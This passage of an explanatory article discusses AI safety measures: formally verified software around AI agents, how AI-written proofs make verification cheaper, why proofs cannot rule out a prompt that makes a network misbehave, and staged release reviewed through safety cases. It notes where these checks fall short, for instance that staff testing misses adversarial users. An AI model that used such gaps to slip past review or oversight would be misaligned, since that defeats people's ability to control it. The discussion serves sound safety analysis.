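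Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He argues that building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple had anticipated this problem. In his model of the incentives, countries and companies could agree to use powerful AI only inside guaranteed systems if this made the world safe enough within 15 years and meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. Ammann's doubts about such an agreement suggest that the critics were right at least about the political difficulty.

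### Cheaper proofs

Formal verification used to be too slow for most software. Ammann cites a US defence programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks, even on a helicopter with people on board, but the effort of proof has historically scaled badly with system size. AI is changing this quickly. In 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, by Hubert and colleagues, described an AI system that had learned to write machine-checked proofs for International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

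Proofs about payment limits, access rules and operating systems should therefore become much cheaper, and the software around an agent could have guarantees that no one would have paid for before. But unlike an olympiad problem, the requirement that an agent harm nobody has no exact statement to prove. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

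A better prover also does not tighten the bounds on a given neural network. A verifier may still have to split on every undecided unit, unless the prover finds some structure in the network that lets the verifier skip most of them. If some prompt makes the model misbehave, the statement that no prompt does so is false, and more proof search cannot prove it.

### Staged release with safety cases

AI companies already widen the use of their models in stages, based on evidence rather than proof. They can present this evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company might review a safety case before a model moves from research to use by staff, and a new one before release.

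This would resemble the general loop, with the people who can use the model as the scope and the review as the check. A model that failed a review would stay at its current stage.

No program can check a safety case the way it can check a certificate, and two careful reviewers may interpret the same evidence differently. Evidence from one stage may also be little help in predicting the next. When the pendulum's safe region grew, the new states were close to ones the algorithm had already measured. But when a company extends access to a model from its staff to the public, the new users include people trying to make it do harm, and few of the staff will have used it that way. If the release goes badly, the company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot return to the previous stage once it has published the weights.
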